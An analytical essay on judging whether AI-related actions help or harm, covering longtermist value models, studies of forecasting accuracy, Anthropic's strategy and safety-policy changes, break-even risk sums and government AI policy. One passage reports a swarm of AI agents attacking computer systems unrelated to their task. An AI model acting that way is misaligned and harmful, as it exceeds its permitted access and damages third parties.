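Here *v_e* is the yearly value on Earth, *v_s* the yearly value around each settled star, *s* the speed of expansion and *t_l* the date it begins. The function *n* gives the number of stars within the distance settlers have reached. Tarsney assumes that settlers set out in a thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light, and that the average star supports 300 million people. The table gives the value of the research grant as a multiple of the public health grant.

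| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | about 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | about 47 million |

With space settlement, the research grant is the better choice if *r* is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Between the second and third rows, *r* falls tenfold and the grant's value rises 10,000-fold, because the difference lasts ten times as long and a sphere that expands for ten times as long encloses a thousand times the volume. The next increase in value is smaller because stars are sparser beyond the Milky Way.

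These results depend heavily on guesses. If the grant cut the risk by one part in ten billion and the solar system came to hold a hundred times as much value as today, the grant would be better than the alternative even without space settlement, as long as *r* stayed below 0.006. Nobody knows *r* to within several powers of ten, and Tarsney shows that this uncertainty favours the research grant. Suppose someone thinks space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and that, if it does, *r* has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one in a million or less. The combined chance is one in a million, and multiplying 47 million by that still leaves the grant worth 47 times the alternative.

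Tarsney is uneasy about this result because nearly all the value comes from outcomes with a probability of perhaps one in 10^18 or less. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of the more extravagant assumptions, such as travel at 80% of the speed of light, could be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thought that was overconfident, but the disagreement shows how little the evidence constrains these probabilities.

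The model measures how much an effect matters once someone has decided that it is good, so it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether an action helps or harms. Tarsney sets harmful side effects aside and assumes that survival is better than extinction. The value of the grant is proportional to *p*, which he notes can be negative. In the third row of the table, a grant that lowered the chance of survival by the same tiny amount would do about 33,000 times as much harm as the public health grant does good.

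Under Tarsney's model, the long-run case for much AI policy work may also be weaker than its supporters suppose. Tarsney expects *r*, the rate at which later events cancel an action's effects, to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or achieve it themselves. A rule about testing AI systems has to change the chance of extinction, or of some other lock-in, to matter for millions of years.

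### Steering between lasting states

Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that we can influence the far future without predicting its history. They call a state that the world tends to stay in once it gets there an attractor state. Extinction is one, and civilisation might also settle into one of several others, some much better than others. Someone trying to bring about a better one needs to know that the world is nearing a point where it could enter different attractor states, which of them is better, and what would make that one more likely, but doesn't need to know details such as who will govern in the year 3000.

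A simple sum shows why the fork could dominate everything else. Let ΔS be the average yearly difference between two actions in the short run, which lasts *t* years, and ΔL the average yearly difference after that, until time *T*. The difference in their expected value is

t × ΔS + (T − t) × ΔL.

Greaves and MacAskill suppose a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years, which gives it an expected lifespan of ten million years. If the short run is a century, the long run is about 100,000 times longer. A hypothetical action that does 1 unit of good a year for a century and 0.0001 units of harm a year afterwards would do 100 units of good and about 1,000 of harm. Its long-run effects, which nobody can observe, would make it harmful overall.

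Tarsney describes how the plan could fail. Some features of institutions and values may have several stable forms and be open to influence only briefly before they become fixed. But if we understand societies too poorly to identify those features, we cannot use the opportunity, and we may spend our effort on things that later generations will change anyway.

Many people in AI safety believe that the next lock-in is close, because the people who control the first superintelligent systems, or the systems' own goals, might determine the future within a decade. That would make prediction look manageable, since people often forecast five or ten years ahead. A closer lock-in also leaves less time for an action's effects to fade beforehand. If an effect has a 5% chance each year of being undone (an illustrative figure), it has a 77% chance of lasting five years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

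A near date helps much less in predicting the direction of the effect. Forecasting is hard when events pass through many unfamiliar steps, however few years they take. If AI compresses a century of technical change into a few years, predicting the end of those years is roughly as hard as predicting the year 2000 from 1900. No past case shows how governments behave when machines do most of the research, or how rival AI systems bargain with each other. If the lock-in is near, present actions could therefore matter a great deal, but its nearness is little evidence of which actions would help.

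### Forecasting an event, an effect and its value

Whether anyone can steer in this way is partly an empirical question, and researchers have been scoring forecasts for decades. Their results are easy to misread because "forecasting" covers three tasks that require different evidence. In the earlier example of the AI testing law, an *event forecast* estimates the probability that the law will pass by 2030. A *conditional forecast* estimates the probability of some result, such as a catastrophic accident, if the law passes and if it does not. A *valuation* estimates how good or bad the long-run future would be in each case. An event forecast helps to describe the baseline, but judging whether the law improves the long-run future requires the other two.

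Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments tend to pass such laws after a frightening accident, and these laws reduce the risk of catastrophe whether or not an accident has happened. All the numbers are invented.

| | Chance of this situation | Chance the law passes | Risk of catastrophe with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an early accident | 50% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
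| No early accident | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The risk is 25% across all the futures in which the law passes and 16% across all those in which it fails. Accurate forecasts of both figures would make the law look dangerous, although it lowers the risk in each row, because it mostly passes in futures that were already more dangerous. A decision-maker needs to know how the law would change the risk, and comparing the two forecasts shows this only if the two sets of futures are otherwise alike.

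Forecasts of what will happen with and without a law are also hard to score. Once the law has passed, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so that half of the forecast usually can't be checked.

### Forecasts checked decades later

Most old predictions are useless as evidence of how well people can predict even events. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that people often worded their predictions too vaguely to tell later whether they had come true. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for similar reasons.

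*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that Tetlock collected from specialists in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen specialists in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts.

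The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The comparison column shows scores for a formula that always predicts the average rate of change for the period, which the researchers knew only with hindsight.

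| Question and horizon | Average-rate formula | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell with time but did not vanish. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to cases in which a country did declare itself a nuclear power and 9% to cases in which it did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) adds that a government would have done better following the nuclear specialists, whatever level of risk it chose as its threshold for acting. Specialists in borders had no such advantage over other forecasters, and errors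 on border questions grew about two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear questions.

That is enough to refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show much more. They chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, the period was fairly calm, and only four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group counted as nuclear specialists. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country, so more careful forecasts may be more accurate.

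People tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates, and most of these forecasters raised their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. A risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of at least one occurrence in a century, since 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63. Someone who underestimates the accumulated risk of events that could undo a reform will overestimate how long the reform will stay locked in.

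The study also shows how a single disaster could undo a good forecasting record. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, against 13% for the others, and they scored better because none were used. If one had been used by 2007, the specialists' average error would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others, so the people with the best record on ordinary questions would have been more wrong about the most important one. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to judge for the same reason. Many years without one could mean that the risk is negligible, or that it is a few per cent a year and we have been lucky.

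The study covers only forecasts of events. The specialists predicted which countries would get nuclear weapons, but they did not have to predict whether a particular treaty or sanction would stop a country from getting them.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI is harder to forecast than borders because it changes fast. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-range questions) and 89 experts gave probabilities for threats to humanity and for many nearer events. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the four-stage design rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

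By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
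| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology and overestimated progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

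Errors about the speed of AI progress can lead to errors about whether an action helps or harms. Someone who in 2022 thought AI was decades away from a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could reasonably have favoured slowly building expertise in government before proposing any law. But that programme might do little good if the systems it was meant to govern arrived before it finished. The mistaken event forecast, about when AI would win the medal, would then have led to a mistaken conditional forecast, about what the programme would achieve if adopted.

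The organisers had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose views on the distant risks to trust. So far, though, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-term risks have all been close to zero. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The resolved questions did not cover the effects of any policy, so even a clear winner would have shown skill only at forecasting events.

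### Forecasts by machines

AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but if the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters in the summer round were still all human.

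In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a different test. Several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and where looking up data helps less.

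Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from 2024, which are now two years old. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the objection is fair. The institute itself acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Wilson's comparison, which does not depend on old human forecasts, found much the same thing as the institute's.

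Someone judging an AI policy can easily get good forecasts of events. A regulator could request hundreds of them, on topics from chip exports to legislative votes, and update them daily. But forecasting contests score answers within months. A typical Metaculus question from the spring was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The contests therefore provide no direct evidence about forecasts for 2050, and their questions are rarely about what difference an action would make.

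### Predicting what an action will change

Randomised experiments can be used to score conditional forecasts, because researchers can collect predictions before anyone sees the results and the control group provides a baseline. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 schemes of payment and encouragement. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. As a group, the experts predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the schemes by effort. This is discouraging for anyone choosing between policies, because the choice depends on how the policies rank.

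Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%, and impartial judges failed to predict which would work best. Scientists had designed the programmes to form lasting habits, but only 8% had an effect that the researchers could still measure after the four weeks ended.

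Neither experiment is a good test of whether people can predict if an action will help or harm. All the gym programmes aimed to increase exercise, so it was easy to guess that one would do some good, and the judges had to estimate how much. The effects of an AI policy are harder to predict in nearly every respect. Companies and foreign governments respond to it strategically, the result may take years to appear, and a national policy can't be tested against a randomly assigned control group of identical countries. People's skill at forecasting these experiments is therefore probably closer to the upper limit of their skill at forecasting AI policy than to the typical level.

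No study tests how well people judge the value of far futures, because nobody will be able to observe how much better or worse the actual future was than the one that did not happen. Tarsney had to assume that survival is good, and Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on somebody knowing which of two possible futures is better. Philosophers disagree about whether success at forecasting events is any reason to trust such judgements.

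The 1997 nuclear forecasts suggest that predicting which countries will get nuclear weapons can be a very different task from predicting nuclear war. In the data from Tetlock and colleagues, people who expected nuclear weapons to spread to more countries were hardly more likely than others to expect a nuclear war in the next century. People who believed that deterrence is fragile were more likely to expect one. Specialists had been much better than others at predicting which countries would get the bomb, but on average they held almost the same view of deterrence as everyone else.

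## How can one tell whether an AI company's choice helps?

Nobody can rerun the past few years without Anthropic, so forecasts of what its founding changed can never be scored for accuracy. Anthropic and the people who fund, work for or regulate it still have to decide what to do next. They can at least judge each choice in steps, by naming the alternative, listing the ways the choice could help or harm, looking for evidence on each, and working out how wrong their guesses would have to be to change the verdict.

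The best documented case is the central choice of Anthropic, whose founders feared AI's dangers and decided to build their own *frontier models*, the most capable models of their day.

### Choosing the alternative

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's aim was to leave the world with less risk from AI than it would face if the company did not exist. That comparison suits the decision to found Anthropic but suits a decision in late 2026 rather badly, because the company can no longer choose never to have existed. If it stopped building models now, its customers and many of its researchers would presumably move to rivals.

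Comparing Anthropic with its non-existence also leaves out the options in between, each of which has its own balance of help and harm. Anthropic could keep building models but stay a step behind the leader, or it could lead but release its models later than it could have.

### How building could help

The most direct benefit is having a more careful developer in the lead. Amodei thinks the chance of disaster depends on how developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If he is right, it matters a good deal who is ahead when models become dangerous. The evidence that Anthropic would be a safer leader is mixed. It has delayed models to its own disadvantage. But in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei described a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computer systems unrelated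 to their task, and acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

A company can also change what its rivals do, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers, but Amodei has a lot to gain from its being true. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the mechanism. His only worry, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that some candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what attracts recruits.

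A better test is whether rivals copy a burdensome commitment. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps across the industry. If other companies do the same, that will count in favour of Amodei's theory, though they might have let evaluators in anyway after a summer of alarming incidents.

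Safety research is another possible benefit. In *The Checklist* (2024), Anthropic's Sam Bowman wrote that the company's safety work depends in large part on its access to frontier technology. Amodei similarly thinks that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers learn a great deal from today's models. But researchers can get access to frontier systems without building them. In 2026 staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data without building a model of their own. They did need a company willing to let them in, and it is hard to know whether there would have been one without Anthropic.

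The company may also influence the rules. Amodei has proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of development, and he does not want federal law to stop states from going further. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, strongly agrees with him about the states. Others distrust Amodei's motive. The blogger Rod Trent reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind took only hours to endorse Amodei's September call for slower progress. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls "frontier" a word that "functions like a moat", a defence against competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

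These interests are a reason to look at what the proposals would do. A rule that bound every company equally would also hold back the leading company, but one that only large companies could afford to follow would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, whatever Amodei intended.

### How building could harm

Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, but he concedes its main drawback, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz takes this as an argument against the whole strategy, because a company that races to superintelligence leads others to race too.

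Some of Anthropic's early backers had expected more restraint. According to a 2024 online discussion, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never firmly promised this in public, but anyone who judged its founding on the assumption that it would stay behind the leading companies was judging something that didn't happen.

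A company can also speed up the race by bringing more capital into it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and noted that more revenue means more money for computing power. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he counted grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If Anthropic had only taken customers from its rivals, growth in the total would not have sped up in this way. But some of the new customers would have bought from another company if Anthropic had not existed, and we can't tell from the revenue figures how many.

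A company known for caution also makes frontier AI development more respectable. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of its responsible practices. He offers this as evidence for the Race to the Top, but it is equally good evidence of harm if those people would otherwise have stayed out of frontier development. If they would have gone to OpenAI or Google instead, Anthropic's reputation did little to speed up the field.

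### How much does one company change the pace?

Most of the disagreement is about acceleration, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released evidence on it in late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

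These figures are easy to misuse, because a company can double its own speed without changing the speed of the field if it is catching up or if its rivals are speeding up for the same reason. The second explanation seems at least partly true. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Since Anthropic and OpenAI sped up at around the same time, much of the acceleration would probably have happened without Anthropic. But the data are also consistent with competition from Anthropic having driven OpenAI to work faster.

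Anthropic's redactions are a better clue to its influence. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the redactions as aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic believes it knows things that could speed up its rivals.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for research. Unlike a chip, an idea can be used by any number of companies at once. Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI progress therefore depends partly on how fast its ideas leak, through departing staff or through rivals who study its products. If its ideas stay secret, Anthropic speeds up other companies mainly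 by competing with them.

All of these sources have a stake in the answer. Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, and OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code. METR took no payment from Anthropic but did accept free use of its models, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, and it depends on the company's goodwill for access. Anthropic had a reason to report a low figure, because its safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. In the public version of its August report, it said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) found that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in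 the private version.

### A break-even sum

With the channels listed, one can ask how large each would have to be for the choice to do harm overall. All the inputs here are invented. Suppose that building frontier models raises the chance of a careful leader by 10 percentage points, and that a careful leader cuts the risk of catastrophe by 15 points. The gain is 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points. Suppose also that the company brings dangerous AI forward by some number of months, and that each month lost adds 0.2 points of risk because there is less time to prepare. The net reduction in risk is

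0.10 × 15 − 0.2 × months.

Building has no net effect if the company accelerates the field by 1.5 ÷ 0.2 = 7.5 months. It helps if the acceleration is less than that and does harm if it is more.

Changing any of the first three numbers by a given proportion moves the break-even point by about the same proportion, so the verdict is most sensitive to whichever input people know least about. The table starts from a central case with four months of acceleration, in which the company lowers the risk by 0.7 points, and varies one input at a time over a range someone might reasonably defend.

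| Input | Central value | Range | Net reduction in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of a careful leader | 10 points | 5 to 20 | −0.05 to +2.2 |
| Risk that a careful leader removes | 15 points | 5 to 25 | −0.3 to +1.7 |
| Risk added by each month lost | 0.2 points | 0.05 to 0.6 | +1.3 to −0.9 |
| Months of acceleration | 4 | 1 to 24 | +1.3 to −3.3 |

Any of the four can reverse the sign, but the months of acceleration matter most because their range is so wide. Guesses about OpenAI's effect ran from weeks to three years, partly because people counted different things. The METR and OpenAI figures do little to narrow the range, since they show each company's speed but not what the field would have done without it.

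Whether one company could plausibly bring dangerous AI forward by a given amount also depends on how much time remains. If dangerous AI would be 60 months away without the company, the company would have to make the whole field about 14% faster (60 ÷ 52.5) to bring it forward by 7.5 months. If it would be only 24 months away, the company would have to make the field about 45% faster (24 ÷ 16.5), which is much less plausible.

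But a month is probably worth more when few are left. Amodei now argues that slowing down by even a year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. If an 18-month slowdown cut the risk from 20% to 10%, each month would be worth about 0.56 percentage points, and the break-even point would drop from 7.5 months to 2.7. With 24 months left, a company would reach that point by making the field about 13% faster, nearly the same as in the 60-month case. So if Amodei is right about slowing down, the acceleration that he admits his company causes does more harm per month. He can reply that losing a month in 2023 did little harm, because researchers could learn little from the models of the time, and that what matters is whether Anthropic shortens the period that has now begun.

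The calculation also shows why Mowshowitz and Amodei can agree on the facts but disagree on the strategy. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's idea of the "top" woefully inadequate, which amounts to saying that a careful leader removes little risk. He also notes Amodei's admission that the Race to the Top still works, less strongly, for a company that is not in front. Suppose the company's research and good example cut risk by 1 point if it leads and 0.8 points if it follows, and that the company brings dangerous AI forward by six months if it leads and two if it follows. With the original inputs, leading reduces risk by 1.5 + 1 − 1.2 = 1.3 points, and following reduces it by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If a careful leader removes only 5 points of risk instead of 15, leading reduces risk by 0.3 points, so following is slightly better. Someone with that view could want Anthropic to exist but to slow down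 until another company is ahead.

### Funding a safety-minded company

An investor deciding whether funding an AI company helps must consider that the company might have raised the money elsewhere. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind and then, with Moskovitz, in Anthropic's first funding round. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* quotes his reasoning as "I want to displace money that doesn't care". By 2023 he thought this plan had failed. He said the companies' leaders worried about AI in private but in public avoided steps that would address the problem.

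Tallinn has since discussed the Anthropic investment with critics online. He thinks the founders could easily have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. If so, his money did not speed up AI, but it may not have improved safety much either. His endorsement could still have mattered. He finds it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to investors who shared their concerns helped the founders recruit at first. Another potential investor had declined largely to avoid signalling approval, which gave Tallinn pause as well. But he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

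"Sign uncertainty sucks", Tallinn wrote in the same exchange, adding that it comes up repeatedly in debates over grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives money away. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. This works as a hedge because if AI advances quickly, safety work needs more money and his shares are worth more. The hedge is imperfect because he cannot use the money until he can sell his shares, and the gains must fund enough safety work to offset any harm the investment did. Tallinn also profits if Anthropic does well, so he has a personal reason to find the policy sound.

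One of the critics argued that the people worried about AI should have agreed not to help start another such company. That changes the action being judged from one investor's choice to the whole community's. A single investor who refuses is easy to replace, but if the whole community had refused, Anthropic might have lost many of its first recruits. The community would also have lost whatever influence it had over the founders. So even if the displacement argument is right about Tallinn's investment, it can be wrong about the community's support as a whole.

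Tallinn also said that, outside AI, he could not recall anyone in his business worrying that a start-up might do more harm than good. He thinks people with such doubts find it harder to raise money. If so, the people who end up funding AI companies will tend to be those who doubt least, which should worry anyone who relies on investors to notice harm.

### Pausing alone

A company that already builds frontier models can still pause or hold a model back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, once committed it not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification is that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could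 take the lead. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time*, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also argued that the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because admitting it would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a fair point about rules that companies enforce on themselves, and the August report on research speed suggests that the temptation remained after the old rule was gone.

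Critics see the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats it as a question of trust, and notes that Karnofsky, who advocated it, was not at Anthropic when the company made the original commitments. Karnofsky also has a stake in the decision, as an employee and the husband of a founder. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company in advance. Defenders answer that a company would pause only if its leaders thought pausing wise, whatever an old document required. That may be realistic, but if so, a careful leader is less valuable, because outsiders have to rely on the judgement of a few executives under commercial pressure.

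Anthropic (2026) has revised the policy four times since February, and version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July. In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Some critics object that the head of a leading company makes a pause less feasible by repeatedly calling it infeasible.

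The break-even calculation can test the argument about rivals. Suppose a company pauses for 1.5 months and loses enough ground to lower the chance of a careful leader by 1 point. With the earlier inputs, that adds 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 points of risk. If rivals carry on and the field reaches dangerous AI only half a month later, the delay removes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points of risk, so the pause does slight harm. If rivals also wait, the field slows by the full 1.5 months, which removes 0.3 points, and nobody loses ground. When the company does lose that ground, the pause breaks even if the field slows by 0.75 months, half the length of the pause. If the company uses the time to fix faults that would have hurt people, that benefit does not depend on rivals, and even a small one could be enough to make the pause helpful overall.

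Anthropic has since tried something close to this. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November the company postponed its newest model's release to strengthen its safeguards, and that Amodei may extend the delay in January. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model. This limit matters more for the pace of the field, because a company that holds back a release but lets its researchers use the model can keep accelerating its own work while outsiders know less about its progress. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones.

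It is too early to tell whether rivals will wait too. The heads of several rivals had welcomed Amodei's call for slower progress in September, but a company can praise a slowdown without giving anything up. It would be better evidence if a rival delayed a valuable model of its own, but only if the delay hurt it commercially. A company also benefits from holding back an agent that customers would not trust.

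In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that each company cross a limit only when it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that such a limit would give companies an incentive to get more from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, so a company could stay within a loss limit and slow down very little.

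Anthropic plans to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei says the next step is for companies to agree to slow down together, which is legally difficult in some forms and will need governments' help.

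## How can one tell whether a government policy on AI helps?

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. A government can remove much of that risk at home, since a law that delays every American developer by three months doesn't put the careful ones further behind their American rivals. But developers in other countries don't have to obey it. Whether a national policy helps or harms therefore depends heavily on how other countries respond, and on how well officials can enforce a rule and correct it later.

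### What changes when a state acts

A rule does little unless officials can enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about proposals to assess every frontier model before its release. Such a requirement would constrain companies only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, has the capacity to carry it out. If CAISI is short of staff, companies will wait for months or get approvals that mean little.

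Companies also reorganize their work to avoid rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that regulation often moves harm elsewhere. For instance, a developer may split a system into parts that each fall below a legal threshold. The paper includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but anyone judging a law should ask where the forbidden activity would go.

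Other states may copy a law, take advantage of it, or retaliate against it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes a world in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it. The team thinks this would slow AI progress but carry a high risk of war, so the policy could achieve its immediate aim and still do harm.

Political support for regulating AI can change faster than a law takes effect. It shifted twice in about three years, and forecasts based on current support would have been wrong both times. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, and governments met for a summit on AI safety. The US federal government later opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which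 would override stronger state laws.

Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verifiers, as saying that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". A weak law can be just as hard to replace as an outdated one. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous model and might forestall stronger rules.

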